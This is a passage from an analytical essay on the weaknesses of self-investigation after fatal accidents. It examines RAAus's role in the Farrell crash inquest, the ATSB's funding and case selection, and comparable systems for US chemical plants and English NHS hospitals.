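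The court accepted the promise and did not compel RAAus to produce documents. In August 2023 the coroner formally included the certificate and RAAus's part in issuing it in the scope of the inquest. The following January, days before the hearings, the head of training development asked a colleague whether the court had his analysis. According to his diary, the colleague said it did not, because nobody had asked for it.

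The head of flight operations was the last witness. Over a day and a half she maintained that she had never doubted the certificate, and said she knew of no other relevant documents. On 2 February 2024, the final day of evidence, counsel for Farrell's partner asked to see some notes she seemed to be relying on. She produced eight pages, which included the federation's email. The coroner adjourned and issued notices compelling RAAus, CASA and the federation to hand over documents. They produced 237 pages, including the file note, the analysis and the diary.

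### The coroner's conclusions and the objections to them

The coroner found that important parts of the head of flight operations' evidence were false. The head of flight operations had doubted both the certificate and the cross-country endorsement and, after the crash, had proposed restricting the instructor's right to test pilots, although she told the court she had not considered auditing him. The coroner also found that RAAus had decided not to reveal the written analysis and had engaged in "a deliberate strategy to hide these key issues from the Court". RAAus's expert had described Farrell as diligent and careful, but the federation's email contradicted this. The coroner referred RAAus's conduct to the Victorian Director of Public Prosecutions and called the case a striking demonstration of why a regulator should not investigate its own matters.

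RAAus argued that it had always genuinely believed paragliding hours counted, and had always counted them in practice. The head of flight operations said there had been about 20 such conversions in 11 years. The coroner could identify only one besides Farrell's, and RAAus had suspended that pilot as soon as it looked into the question. The coroner thought RAAus had constructed its reading of the manual after the event as a justification. He accepted that some officials may now believe this interpretation, but not that RAAus had held it when it issued the certificate.

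RAAus's officers made a different complaint, about fairness. Lawyers for the chief executive and the head of flight operations pointed out that the coroner had criticised both officers before either had given evidence about the newly discovered documents. The coroner replied that at a further hearing in April 2024 he had made his concerns plain, and had three times offered RAAus the chance to call witnesses who could explain the documents. RAAus had declined. The chair's lawyers said that nobody had established how complete or accurate the diary was, and that the documents were not obviously relevant to the inquest. The coroner thought the documents were clear enough as written and fell clearly within the inquest's published scope.

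These answers are stronger against RAAus than against the individuals. In April 2024 the three officers were relying on RAAus's lawyers, though their individual interests may have differed from the organisation's. The coroner saw no sensible complaint in this, because it was already obvious how serious the documents were. Even so, a prosecutor would need to prove much more about what each person knew and intended.

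He also ordered RAAus to pay a third of the partner's reasonable legal expenses. People at a Victorian inquest normally pay their own costs, but a coroner can order otherwise when someone has acted unreasonably. RAAus denied acting unreasonably or prolonging the inquest. The coroner held that its failure to disclose had led directly to the extra hearing and lengthened the questioning of two witnesses.

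### What has happened since

A month after the findings, Neilson (2025) reported in *Aviation body to face criminal investigation following fatal crash* that both CASA and the prosecutors would investigate. The headline slightly overstates the referral, which, as Australian Flying explained, left the prosecutors to review the evidence and decide what charges to bring, if any. The prosecutors do not seem to have announced a decision. Cosoleto reported in *Aviation body referred to prosecutors after pilot death* that Farrell's partner and her lawyers said they were looking into "legal avenues" of their own.

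According to the Coroners Court of Victoria's *Recommendations Report* (2026), by April 2026 CASA had accepted in full the recommendations to review the conduct of RAAus and its officers and to have the manual amended to clarify which experience counts and what an aeroplane is. RAAus was still considering a recommendation to adopt standard training records in a CASA-approved form. RAAus had announced in November 2022 that it would stop investigating fatal accidents, and the ATSB (2025) turned down the coroner's request to take over those investigations.

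### Where the conflict did its damage

The conflict of interest did little to hinder the search for the immediate cause. An outsider could examine the GPS unit, the engine and the weather forecast, and RAAus had no obvious reason to resist the conclusion that the pilot had flown into cloud.

Nearly all the evidence about the licensing decision, however, belonged to RAAus. It kept the notes on Farrell's record, employed the person who had assessed his application, and was the natural body to ask what its own manual meant. Some of the rest came from Farrell's partner, who supplied his paragliding logbook and went back to the crash site to recover papers the investigators had left behind. Most families could not have done that, and few would have known which hours to question. If she had known less about flying, the inquest might well have concluded that a careful pilot had made an inexplicable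 mistake.

Self-investigation is therefore likely to fail most where the investigator's own decisions may have contributed to the incident. If a bracket had cracked in the Jabiru's engine, RAAus's knowledge of the aircraft type would have been valuable, and it would have had a fairly small stake in the findings. But RAAus has the most to lose from an investigation into whether the pilot should have had a certificate, and it holds most of the evidence.

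Self-investigation seems only partly to blame for all this. Most of the concealment the coroner described took place after RAAus had withdrawn, when it was only a party with something to lose, and any airline or manufacturer might hide documents in the same way. But before that, the police had relied on RAAus for expertise for two months while it was partly the subject of the inquiry. Its long record of helping coroners also explains why this one trusted it to volunteer documents, which he might not have done with an ordinary company facing a lawsuit.

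The case also contains some evidence in favour of insiders. The head of flight operations reported her own possible error, and a colleague who knew the manual worked out what had gone wrong in less than a day, 33 days after the crash. The coroner reached the same conclusion about the certificate almost 28 months later, after six days of hearings. RAAus had the skill to investigate itself, and at least two of its staff were candid with their superiors, but it had no obligation or incentive to pass the result on.

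### Which safeguards would have helped

Recusal is the obvious remedy, but replacing one official does not help much when the next one answers to the same chief executive. The head of flight operations should not have gone to the crash site as an investigator, since she knew better than anyone who had approved the pilot. RAAus replaced her on 21 October, but her replacement's frank analysis went no further than his superiors. RAAus's withdrawal as an organisation was also flawed, because the police lost their specialist advisers while RAAus kept the files. A body that steps aside should have to hand over its records and give the real reason for withdrawing.

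Compulsory disclosure worked as soon as the coroner tried it. He had the power to demand documents throughout, and if he had used it in 2023, he could have questioned the head of flight operations about the file note when she was in the witness box. But it is hard to know what to demand. A standing duty to produce everything relevant, whether or not anyone asks, would remove the excuse recorded in the diary. It could also lead people to write less down, as the diary's "nothing to be written" suggests. The ATSB's legal protection for compelled answers might have made it easier for the head of flight operations to tell an investigator what she had told her chief executive. It would have done less to reassure RAAus itself, which was worried about being sued.

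A duty to notify CASA would have settled the argument about the manual fairly quickly. When the court eventually asked CASA whether paragliding hours counted, CASA said plainly that they did not. But CASA approves the manual and oversees RAAus, so it has its own reasons to prefer some explanations to others and would have been a poor choice to lead the investigation.

An outside lead investigator, with RAAus staff as technical advisers, would probably have been the most useful change. That investigator would have asked for the licensing file in the first weeks and could have questioned the flying instructor about those 3.3 hours. The instructor left a written statement but died before the inquest began, so nobody could cross-examine him.

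A later crash suggests how this might work. In November 2024 a 20-year-old pilot, his brother and their cousin died near West Sale, also in Victoria. The pilot had trained at an RAAus school, but his aircraft was on the national register, so the ATSB investigated. *Flight training under the microscope after fatal Gippsland crash* (Nelson, 2026) reports that the school had given him an online instructor examination in which every correct answer was "A", and that he had answered "A" to 47 of the 50 questions. The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2026), released 14 months after the crash, found that RAAus's examination system lacked sufficient controls to ensure that its members had the required knowledge. Nelson also reported that RAAus had suspended the school's graduates, and that CASA had failed to check whether they had used their certificates to obtain CASA licences.

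The comparison between the two cases is imperfect because RAAus already knew about problems at the school and had acted on some of them before the crash. It also told the ATSB that it had drafted stronger examination rules by then. Its chair warned against drawing broad conclusions from one accident. Still, the ATSB examined the self-regulator's controls as a normal part of its job, and published its findings while RAAus could still act on them. In June 2026 RAAus told its schools to hold examinations in person under a senior instructor. A new edition of its manual, with further controls, was still awaiting CASA's approval that November.

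An outside lead for every crash would be expensive, so RAAus would need a rule for when to bring one in. RAAus certifies the pilots who fly under its rules, so a rule based on that alone would cover nearly all its accidents. A narrower rule could apply when an official who made a decision about the pilot, instructor or aircraft would otherwise take part in the investigation, or when anyone raises a specific doubt about such a decision. Farrell's case met both conditions, the first when the head of flight operations arrived at the wreck and the second a month later, with the statement from Farrell's partner.

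## Limited budgets and the deaths that no specialist investigates

In Australia, the obvious source of an outside lead investigator is the ATSB. In November 2022, while RAAus was still deciding what to do about the Farrell case, it asked the ATSB to investigate another crash, which had killed two people, but the ATSB declined. Less than three weeks later, RAAus announced that it would stop investigating fatal accidents itself. That left the work to state police and coroners, who rarely have aviation specialists.

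### The collision near Gympie

The crash happened in early November at Kybong, near the Queensland town of Gympie, when a powered aeroplane on RAAus's register collided with a glider. RAAus's acting chief executive, Maxine Milera, asked the ATSB's chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, for an independent investigation. He told her there would not be one, and the Queensland police took on the case for the coroner.

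Aviation commentators found this hard to understand, because the ATSB had just published a report on a Jabiru that had lost its propeller with no injuries and little damage. Mitchell told Australian Flying that Jabiru designs and builds its aircraft in Australia and that others of the same type fly overseas or on the national register, so the propeller loss might have revealed a fault affecting many owners. The Kybong collision was an "operational event" between two foreign-built aircraft. Neither aircraft met the bureau's usual condition, because the aeroplane was on RAAus's register and the glider, although on the national register, had no engine.

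Mitchell applied the policy consistently, but it favours hardware faults. A collision can also hold lessons for pilots who will never fly either type of aircraft, because everyone who uses a small airfield depends on seeing other aircraft and hearing their radio calls. RAAus's chair argued that the bureau's own priorities should have led it to investigate, given the risk to all airspace users. Later figures give his argument some support. In 2024–25 Australia recorded 41 accidents and serious incidents in which aircraft collided or came too close, compared with a ten-year average of 35, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Australian National Aviation Safety Plan Annual Report* (2026). The department linked the rise mainly to flying instruction and aerial work, so the figures don't show that recreational pilots are the main problem.

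Mitchell could have accepted the case under the policy's existing exception for wider safety problems if the ATSB had had staff to spare.

### Why RAAus stopped

RAAus announced its decision on 29 November, five days after withdrawing from the Farrell investigation. The chair gave several reasons in a message to members, which Australian Flying reported. Members were paying for something that was not a core activity, and staff faced health and safety risks at crash sites. RAAus could not share its reports with other pilots because they belonged to the coroner. Critics accused it of lacking independence, and it had none of the protection that the Transport Safety Investigation Act gives the ATSB.

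The chair added that RAAus's help had "masked" the ATSB's absence. RAAus planned to lobby the federal government to fund more ATSB accident investigations, and it probably intended the withdrawal partly as pressure. It is unclear how much the Farrell case influenced the timing. The chair's message focused on Kybong, but by then senior people at RAAus had known for more than five weeks that they might have certified Farrell in error.

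*Non-inquest findings into the deaths of Pilot 1 and Pilot 2* (Bain, 2024) describes an earlier crash that shows the kind of work RAAus had been contributing. In April 2020, two pilots in south-east Queensland were practising landing and taking off again without stopping when their aircraft stopped climbing, hit power lines and caught fire. RAAus examined the wreckage, the maintenance history, the weather and video from a camera on a parked aircraft, and concluded that the pilots had probably had too little runway left to land again. The police crash unit investigated separately. In 2022 RAAus asked the ATSB to help with the propeller mechanism and the sound on the video. A specialist in Melbourne analysed the engine, and the propeller went to New Zealand. The reports reached the coroner in 2023, and she made her findings in August 2024, more than four years after the crash.

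That was slow, partly because of pandemic restrictions, and RAAus was again examining the records of people it had approved. But it had staff who knew which parts to send away and what to ask about them. Since the withdrawal, it has helped police from a distance. In its annual report for 2024–25, RAAus counted five fatal accidents, and its staff did not go to any of the sites. The accidents killed eight people, including two in an aircraft on the national register.

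It is not entirely clear that RAAus was free to stop. Bain wrote that the civil aviation regulations did not require RAAus to investigate fatal crashes. In its reply to the coroner in the Farrell case, the ATSB (2025) pointed out that the regulations require self-regulators to identify hazards in their operations and to provide for investigations in their "exposition", the document that describes how they work. Both statements can be right if RAAus must have a procedure for investigating safety problems but may decide which ones to investigate. RAAus and the ATSB could then each reasonably regard investigating a fatal crash as someone else's responsibility.

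Police are a weak substitute for specialist investigators. Lawrie thought it unreasonable to expect Victoria Police to maintain a team trained for aircraft crashes, and smaller forces would find it even harder. The police can guard a site, interview witnesses and hire an engineer, and a coroner can retain pilots as experts, as happened in the Farrell case. But the police may move the wreck before anyone trained in air accidents sees it, and nobody has the job of comparing one crash with the next.

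### What the two bodies can afford

RAAus had revenue of about A$3.37 million in 2023, the vast majority of it from its members. Only 4 to 5%, or at most about A$170,000, came through CASA, and RAAus's chair told the Farrell inquest that none of its funding was for accident investigation. In 2024–25, RAAus spent a little over A$250,000, more than it had received through CASA in 2023, on legal costs for an inquest into a member's death, presumably Farrell's.

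The ATSB's budget is about nine times as large, but it also has to cover rail and shipping. According to its budget statement, it plans to spend A$31.3 million in 2026–27, down from about A$33.9 million the year before, when it expected a deficit of A$2.0 million. Average staffing stays at 110. The government has announced A$4.07 million for the bureau in 2026–27 under "Supporting Transport Priorities", and similar sums for the three years after that. But the bureau's ordinary government funding rises by only about A$0.4 million, so most of the new money appears to replace funding that was due to end.

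The Department of Infrastructure found that the bureau was already missing its target for finishing investigations on time in 2024–25. Operators and regulators had dealt with 63% of the aviation safety issues the bureau raised, slightly below the 65% target.

The ATSB receives 6,000 to 7,000 reports of aviation occurrences a year and can investigate around 60, or about 1%. This figure understates its coverage of serious events, because most reports concern minor ones. In 2017, the bureau counted 196 aircraft in accidents, 203 in serious incidents and 5,790 in lesser incidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Sixty investigations would equal about 15% of the accidents and serious incidents, or about 31% of the accidents alone. These percentages are rough, because a collision between two aircraft counts twice and the bureau also investigates some lesser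 incidents.

For recreational flying, the 1% figure misleads in the opposite direction, because it is an average over all reports and doesn't show how few fatal accidents involving RAAus-registered aircraft the ATSB investigates. The share of fatal accidents that a specialist investigates, calculated separately for each kind of flying, would be more informative.

In 2024, 27 people died in 20 light-aircraft crashes in Australia, according to the Lokmat Times' *Australia's fatal light aircraft crashes claim 27 lives in 2024* (2025). The bureau has the capacity for 60 investigations, so it could probably have investigated all 20 crashes, although some investigations take far more work than others and it would have had to drop other cases. Some fatal crashes therefore go uninvestigated because of how the bureau sets its priorities, as well as because it is short of money.

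### The coroners' warnings and the replies

Coroners had been raising this problem for more than a decade. Inquests had considered whether sport bodies could investigate fatal crashes, and whether those bodies or the ATSB needed more money to do it. These included the Queensland inquest into Samuel Beresford's death, which ended in 2013, and a later Victorian inquest into Jordan Pang's. Coroner Jamieson returned to the subject after Ian Cook and his passenger, Quoc Huong Vu, died in a powered hang glider, calling it "a recurring theme" that the ATSB left such cases to organisations that did not always have the expertise, funding or equipment to investigate them properly.

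Jamieson recommended that the federal transport department consider measures to ensure that the ATSB directly investigated every fatal civil aviation accident. The department rejected this in January 2019. It replied that the ATSB was independent and decided which accidents to investigate, and that the ATSB's current approach matched the government's expectations.

The ATSB gave a different explanation during the Cook investigation, telling the coroner's staff that it prioritised the travelling public and did not generally investigate where a self-administering organisation oversaw the flying. In November 2022, one of its directors told the Victorian police that the government had "directed" the ATSB to investigate recreational accidents only by exception as long as self-regulation continued.

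The department said the choice was the ATSB's, while the ATSB said it was following the government's direction. Both were partly right, because the bureau picks the cases, but the minister sets its general priorities and the government sets its budget. A coroner seeking a general change could not easily tell who had the power to make it.

The Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, recorded a more cautious recommendation that the ATSB investigate fatal recreational accidents only as far as its budget allowed. This would have changed very little, because the bureau could have complied without investigating any, as long as it had spent its money elsewhere.

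In February 2025, Lawrie recommended that the ATSB investigate all fatal accidents involving RAAus-registered aircraft. This was narrower than Jamieson's proposal, which would also have included gliders and hang gliders. In its reply in August, the ATSB accepted that investigating these deaths had a public benefit and expressed sympathy for relatives seeking answers, but said its resources had not changed. It offered to keep helping other investigators when it could, as it had recently done for the New South Wales police after an aircraft crashed into water near Scotts Head. It also told Lawrie that the government was considering a review of the ATSB's funding.

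John Skerritt, a former head of Australia's medicines regulator, had carried out that review. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Transport Safety and Investigation Bodies Financial Sustainability Review*, he spent six months examining CASA, the ATSB and the maritime safety regulator. His terms of reference covered whether they had enough funding to meet their legal responsibilities, where they might save money, and whether they could recover more of their costs from industry. He gave his report to the minister, Catherine King, on 27 February 2024.

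By December 2025, the government had still not responded. Senator Matthew Canavan asked officials why it was taking so long, and one replied that some findings might relate to future budgets, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Question on notice no. 284* (2025). Officials also confirmed that the department had given the minister advice on the review, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Question on notice no. 285* (2025). The written answer to Canavan was that the government was "currently considering the review", nearly the same answer the ATSB had given Lawrie four months earlier. The department's page still listed the review as under consideration in January 2026, and no public response seems to have followed. The ATSB received its new money in the May 2026 budget, and the review may have influenced that decision, but the ATSB's budget statement does not link the money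 to Skerritt's work.

### Whether passengers should come first

The case for selective investigation is that the ATSB should spend a limited budget where it can prevent the most harm. Airline passengers can't inspect the aircraft or judge the pilot, while recreational pilots generally know they are taking a risk. An airliner crash can also kill far more people. A full Boeing 737 carries more people than would die in 20 years of RAAus flying at eight deaths a year. The national aviation safety plan reflects this priority by aiming for no fatal accidents in commercial air transport, but only for fewer accidents in other kinds of flying.

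Investigators can also learn less from some recreational crashes. Farrell flew into cloud without the necessary training and instruments, which Lawrie described as a "notorious" danger. CASA's safety magazine was warning pilots about it in 2006 under the headline "178 seconds to live". Another report explaining that pilots lose control in cloud might save very few lives.

Lawrie argued that the ATSB's policy had depended on self-regulators to investigate, and that this was no longer a safe assumption. The largest of them had stopped investigating fatal accidents, and the Farrell case had shown the danger of relying on a self-regulator when its own licensing or training was in question. He didn't claim that recreational pilots deserved the same priority as passengers. He noted that the minister expected the ATSB to keep reviewing its investigation policies, and wrote that if it kept this one,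 a large part of civil aviation would have no "expert investigative capability for serious and fatal accidents".

This is a strong argument that somebody should fill the gap, but a weaker one that the ATSB should do so within its present budget, because Lawrie did not say which investigations it should give up. Coroners see the families of pilots whose deaths nobody has explained, but they cannot identify the passengers who are alive because the ATSB investigated a near miss at an airport.

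The better objection to the policy, I think, would be practical: the ATSB has to choose its cases before it knows what they contain.

The Farrell crash looked like a familiar kind of accident, and the licensing problem emerged mainly because his partner knew enough about flying to raise it. A short initial inquiry into every fatal crash would help the bureau choose which ones to pursue, even if it pursued only a few. The NTSB similarly investigates every accident but varies the depth.

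Statistics can reveal some risks without an investigation of each accident. At a workshop in May 2026, CASA, RAAus and people from the sector reviewed data from 2015 to 2025. They found that more occurrences happened during landing than in any other phase of flight, and that aircraft with fewer flying hours had higher occurrence rates, according to CASA's *Recreational flying (RAAus) sector safety risk profile*. The owners of these aircraft may still be learning to handle them, or the aircraft may have undiscovered defects. Someone has to investigate individual accidents to find out which.

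### What the ATSB found in Gippsland

The crash near West Sale, in the Gippsland region, is a useful comparison because the pilot had trained under RAAus but the ATSB investigated. The immediate cause was again fairly ordinary. Investigators worked out from tracking data and security camera footage that the aircraft had stalled in a steep turn about 220 feet above the ground, too low to recover (ATSB, *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving a Morgan Cougar Mk1*, 2026).

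They then looked at why the pilot might have flown that way. His examination papers contained several errors about stalling, and they concluded that he probably did not understand that an aircraft stalls at a higher speed in a steeper turn. Interviews and records showed that training and examinations at his flying school were irregular. He and two other pilots had bought the aircraft only 11 days before the crash, and he had received no training in handling it. Local pilots had spoken to him several times about risky flying, but nobody had reported him to the authorities.

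The investigators also examined what made the occupants' injuries worse. The aircraft was amateur-built, and its front seatbelts, which probably came from a car, failed in the impact. A fuel tank between the engine and the instrument panel burst and fed a fire. CASA's guidance for amateur builders covered seatbelts but did not address where to put the fuel tank or how the seats and landing gear should absorb an impact.

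Some of these findings affected two other pilots who had no connection with the crash. They held CASA licences based on certificates that RAAus had suspended because of the problems at the school. The ATSB (2026) announced that CASA now checks its own records whenever a self-regulator suspends someone.

If the same pilot had made the same turn in a two-seater on RAAus's register instead of the national one, the bureau's policy would normally have left the crash to the Victorian police. His training and RAAus's examination system would still have had the same weaknesses. RAAus might well have connected the crash to those weaknesses itself, since it had suspended the school's chief instructor three months earlier, but it would then have been judging its own examinations.

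This investigation shows that the type of register is a poor guide to how much investigators can learn from a crash, though one case is not enough to tell how often recreational crashes would reveal problems like these.

### What full coverage might cost

The ATSB has not published the cost of investigating every fatal accident involving aircraft on RAAus's register, but its budget allows a rough estimate. Dividing its planned expenses by its 110 staff gives about A$280,000 per person, including offices, travel and equipment. The estimate below assumes five fatal accidents a year, as in 2024–25. The main uncertainty is how much staff time each investigation would take.

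| Staff time per accident | Cost per accident | Cost of five a year | Share of ATSB's planned expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | A$140,000 | A$0.7 million | 2% |
| One year | A$280,000 | A$1.4 million | 5% |
| Two years | A$570,000 | A$2.8 million | 9% |

Another method gives a figure near the top of this range. If the ATSB's entire budget went on its 60 or so aviation investigations, each would cost about A$520,000, and five would cost A$2.6 million. This overstates the average, because the same budget pays for rail and marine investigations and for keeping national safety records. But a fatal crash probably takes more work than the average case. Remote sites add to the expense. At Lucyvale, vehicles couldn't reach Farrell's aircraft until someone had cut a track through the bush.

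The number of accidents is also uncertain. Five is the count for a single year, and it may include one that the ATSB would have investigated anyway, because two of the dead were in an aircraft on the national register. Older figures suggest a reasonable upper limit. Between 2005 and 2014, fatal accidents in Australia involved 254 aircraft, of which 160 were general aviation aircraft on the national register, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The other 94, about nine a year, include recreational aircraft and all other types. Nine investigations, at a year of staff time each, would cost about A$2.6 million.

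Investigating accidents involving RAAus aircraft alone would therefore plausibly cost between A$1 million and A$3 million a year. The middle estimate of A$1.4 million is about a third of the ATSB's new funding for 2026–27. It is also more than 40% of RAAus's 2023 revenue, or about A$140 a year for each of its roughly 10,000 members, which helps explain why RAAus wanted the government to pay. The cost would be closer to A$0.7 million if investigators wrote short reports on most of the accidents and did a full investigation only where the first inquiries found something unusual.

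## Chemical plants and hospitals: local investigations below a small national investigator

Companies that run American chemical plants, and English hospitals, have to investigate many of their own serious incidents, and a small national investigator in each country picks a few for closer study. This should leave fewer incidents unexamined than in Australian recreational flying, where someone can die in a crash that no specialist has a clear duty to investigate. But the arrangement relies on organisations to be candid about themselves when nobody may be checking.

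### What a chemical company has to investigate

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued its process safety rules in 1992. They apply to plants that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals or flammable materials. The operator must investigate every incident that caused a catastrophic release and every near miss that could reasonably have caused one.

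The investigation has to start within 48 hours of the incident. The team must include someone who knows the process, and a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved. Its written report covers what happened, the factors that contributed and any recommendations. The company must then deal with the recommendations, record what it did, go through the report with the affected workers and keep it for five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has very similar rules for plants that could endanger their neighbours.

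OSHA's rules don't require an investigator from outside the company, and they don't stop managers from investigating their own decisions. The company doesn't have to send OSHA the report, although an inspector can ask for it. Companies must file a shorter account with the EPA, which covers five years of serious accidents, their known causes and the changes made afterwards.

The list of chemicals also leaves a gap. In 2002 the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the national investigator for chemical accidents, studied 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions. More than half involved chemicals outside the OSHA and EPA rules, so those rules would not have required anyone to investigate them.

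The EPA tightened its rules in 2024, requiring companies to look for root causes after a serious accident and to bring in outside auditors. Under President Trump, it has planned to scrap these requirements, according to Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'*.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, shows how far a company's account can differ from an outsider's. BP's interim report, two months later, concentrated on operators and supervisors who had not followed procedures. A fuller company report that December also criticised the refinery's management. The CSB's 2007 report traced the disaster to failings at every level of the corporation, including cuts in spending. The CSB also found that BP had not properly investigated eight earlier serious releases from the same vent stack. The duty to investigate near misses was already in force for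 most or all of the period of those releases, but it does little good if a company doesn't recognise a near miss or chooses not to acknowledge one.

It is hard to know how typical BP was. Nobody seems to have measured the quality of company reports across the industry, probably because nobody collects them.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress, frustrated with how existing agencies investigated chemical disasters, created the CSB in 1990 and modelled it on the NTSB, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The board began work in 1998 and has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Like the ATSB, it can demand evidence but can't order a change, and claimants can't use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages.

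Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told WTOP News that the Chemical Safety Board can also look beyond broken rules to causes such as tired workers or neglected maintenance. After a toxic leak killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the board blamed deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between operators. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them.

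The law requires the CSB to investigate every accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage, but it has never had the staff to do so. For two decades it didn't have a reliable list of such accidents, because it had not issued the reporting rule that Congress asked for. In 2019 a court ordered it to issue the rule. Since 2020, companies have had to tell the CSB within eight hours about any release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least US$1 million of property damage.

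The board receives roughly 100 of these reports a year and opens only a handful of full investigations, very roughly one for every 20 reported accidents. Like the ATSB, it investigates selectively, but there is a company report for most of the cases it declines. In January 2025 the CSB also began publishing short summaries of accidents it had not fully investigated. The summaries rely largely on what the companies told it, so they make the companies' findings public without testing them very far.

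The board's budget has been US$14.4 million since 2023, about a tenth of the NTSB's, and it has fewer than 50 employees.

### Late reports and the attempts to close the board

A board this small falls behind easily. An explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killed seven people in April 2010, and the CSB did not publish its final report until May 2014. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also audits the CSB, found that it was not completing investigations on time. Money was only part of the problem, as the inspector general pointed to staff turnover and the lack of a plan for clearing old cases and of proper measures of progress.

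Later audits warned about the board itself, which had only one member for more than a year from 2020. By mid-2022 the CSB had 17 overdue investigations. It cleared them by the end of 2023 with about the same budget as it has now, which suggests that management and appointments had mattered a good deal. They may matter again, since three of the five board seats were vacant in May 2026.

President Trump has repeatedly proposed eliminating the CSB's funding since his first term, and Congress has kept the board open each time, as Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* recounts. The White House argues that the CSB duplicates what the EPA and OSHA can already do. There is some overlap, since several agencies may interview the same workers and examine the same pipes after a large accident, but the EPA and OSHA are mainly looking for violations.

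A chemical tank ruptured at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026, killing 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day. The following week, in the latest attempt to cut the board's budget, a committee of the House of Representatives considered a bill that would have reduced it to about US$8.2 million. At the same cost per head, that would pay for fewer than 30 people. The committee instead approved US$14 million, in line with the year before, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

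Congress had still not settled the matter in late November. A stopgap law signed on 2 September funds federal agencies until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Negotiations over the full-year budget were deadlocked, and the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026), described a government shutdown as increasingly possible. The board has therefore survived another attempt to close it, but started a major investigation without knowing its budget for the following year.

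The CSB had also criticised the administration's plan for the EPA's rules, calling it "a significant step backwards". The president had first tried to close the board years earlier, so this criticism can't explain why he wanted to. But if the plan and the closure both went through, companies could investigate less thoroughly, and the body best placed to notice would no longer exist.

### How English hospitals investigate

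Public bodies called NHS trusts run most hospitals in England. Until recently, a trust had to treat incidents above a certain level of harm as "serious" and investigate each within 60 working days. NHS England, the service's national management, concluded that this produced many hurried reports on similar events and little improvement. In 2022 it introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which trusts adopted over the following year or so.

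Each trust now studies its own record of incidents, complaints and risks, and writes a plan listing the kinds of incident it will investigate in depth. Its local commissioners, the regional bodies that pay for care, have to agree to the plan. For other incidents, the trust can use a quicker method, such as a meeting of the staff involved soon after the event. A hospital that has investigated ten similar falls and is acting on the findings can investigate an unfamiliar drug error instead of another fall.

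A trust must still fully investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. It must also investigate any "never event", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and the death of any patient detained under mental health law if there is reason to suspect that problems in care contributed. Staff involved in an incident and their direct managers can't lead the investigation, which is a stricter rule than OSHA's. But the investigator usually still works for the trust, and the trust's board approves the report. Commissioners used to check and close each serious case, but now they oversee the system as a whole.

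The framework is sensible where a trust is honest and well run. Its weakness is that the trust makes the first judgement about whether poor care caused a death, and that judgement determines whether a full investigation is compulsory.

### How good the local investigations have been

The best figures predate the framework. In 2015 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints that the NHS has failed to resolve, reviewed 150 cases of alleged serious or avoidable harm. It judged that 40% of the hospitals' investigations were not good enough to find out what had happened. In 73% of the cases where the ombudsman found clear failings, the hospital had found none. The complaints came from people who remained dissatisfied, so the sample probably exaggerates how bad the average investigation was.

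Other failures came before any investigation began. Connor Sparrowhawk, an 18-year-old with epilepsy and a learning disability, drowned in a bath at an NHS unit in Oxford in July 2013. Southern Health, the trust responsible, at first attributed his death to natural causes. His family pressed for an outside investigation, which concluded in 2014 that the death was preventable, and in 2015 an inquest jury found that neglect had contributed to it. Mazars, an accountancy firm, then examined how the trust had handled other deaths over four years and counted 1,454 unexpected deaths, of which the trust had investigated 272. Southern Health disputed the firm's methods, and many of the deaths may have had nothing to do with its care, though the trust could hardly know which ones without investigating them.

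In 2022, an independent review of maternity care at the Shrewsbury and Telford trust, led by the midwife Donna Ockenden, found that 201 babies might have survived with better care. The trust had reviewed some maternity cases through its own process, and Ockenden found that it had wrongly downgraded serious incidents, apparently to avoid outside scrutiny. This can happen in any system that lets an organisation classify its own incidents.

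INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, has long objected to trusts investigating the deaths of detained psychiatric patients. An independent ombudsman investigates deaths in prison in England, but when someone dies while detained in a psychiatric hospital, the trust that was holding them usually investigates, and the coroner may rely heavily on its report. The trust is then in much the same position as RAAus in the Farrell case.

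It is less clear whether the new framework has improved investigations. In January 2025 the national investigator reported on how mental health services learn from deaths. It found that the quality of investigations varied, staff were afraid of blame and families often felt shut out. No one seems to have repeated the ombudsman's comparison for investigations done under the framework.

### HSSIB and its protected evidence

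The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is the national investigator for English healthcare. The government set up its predecessor in 2017, modelling it on accident investigators in other industries, and gave it a legal basis and its present name in 2023. HSSIB can investigate safety incidents in NHS or private care, enter premises and demand documents. Its investigations do not assign blame, and recipients of its recommendations must reply in writing.

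Anyone can send HSSIB a concern. It chooses its cases by weighing how much harm a problem does, how widespread it is and whether the NHS could learn something new from a national investigation. The health secretary can also direct it to investigate, as happened with its work on mental health wards. Its predecessor aimed for up to 30 national investigations a year, far fewer than the number of incidents that trusts handle.

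HSSIB usually studies a type of problem, such as giving a patient the wrong medicine, and may use one patient's case as an example. It doesn't normally check whether a trust reached the right conclusion about a particular death, so a family that distrusts the hospital's report can't expect HSSIB to redo the investigation.

The law protects what people tell HSSIB in a "safe space". Anyone who discloses interview notes, statements or similar material without authority commits an offence. HSSIB may release material to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Otherwise, anyone who wants the material must generally persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations. The High Court also decides whether HSSIB's reports can be used as evidence in cases about liability.

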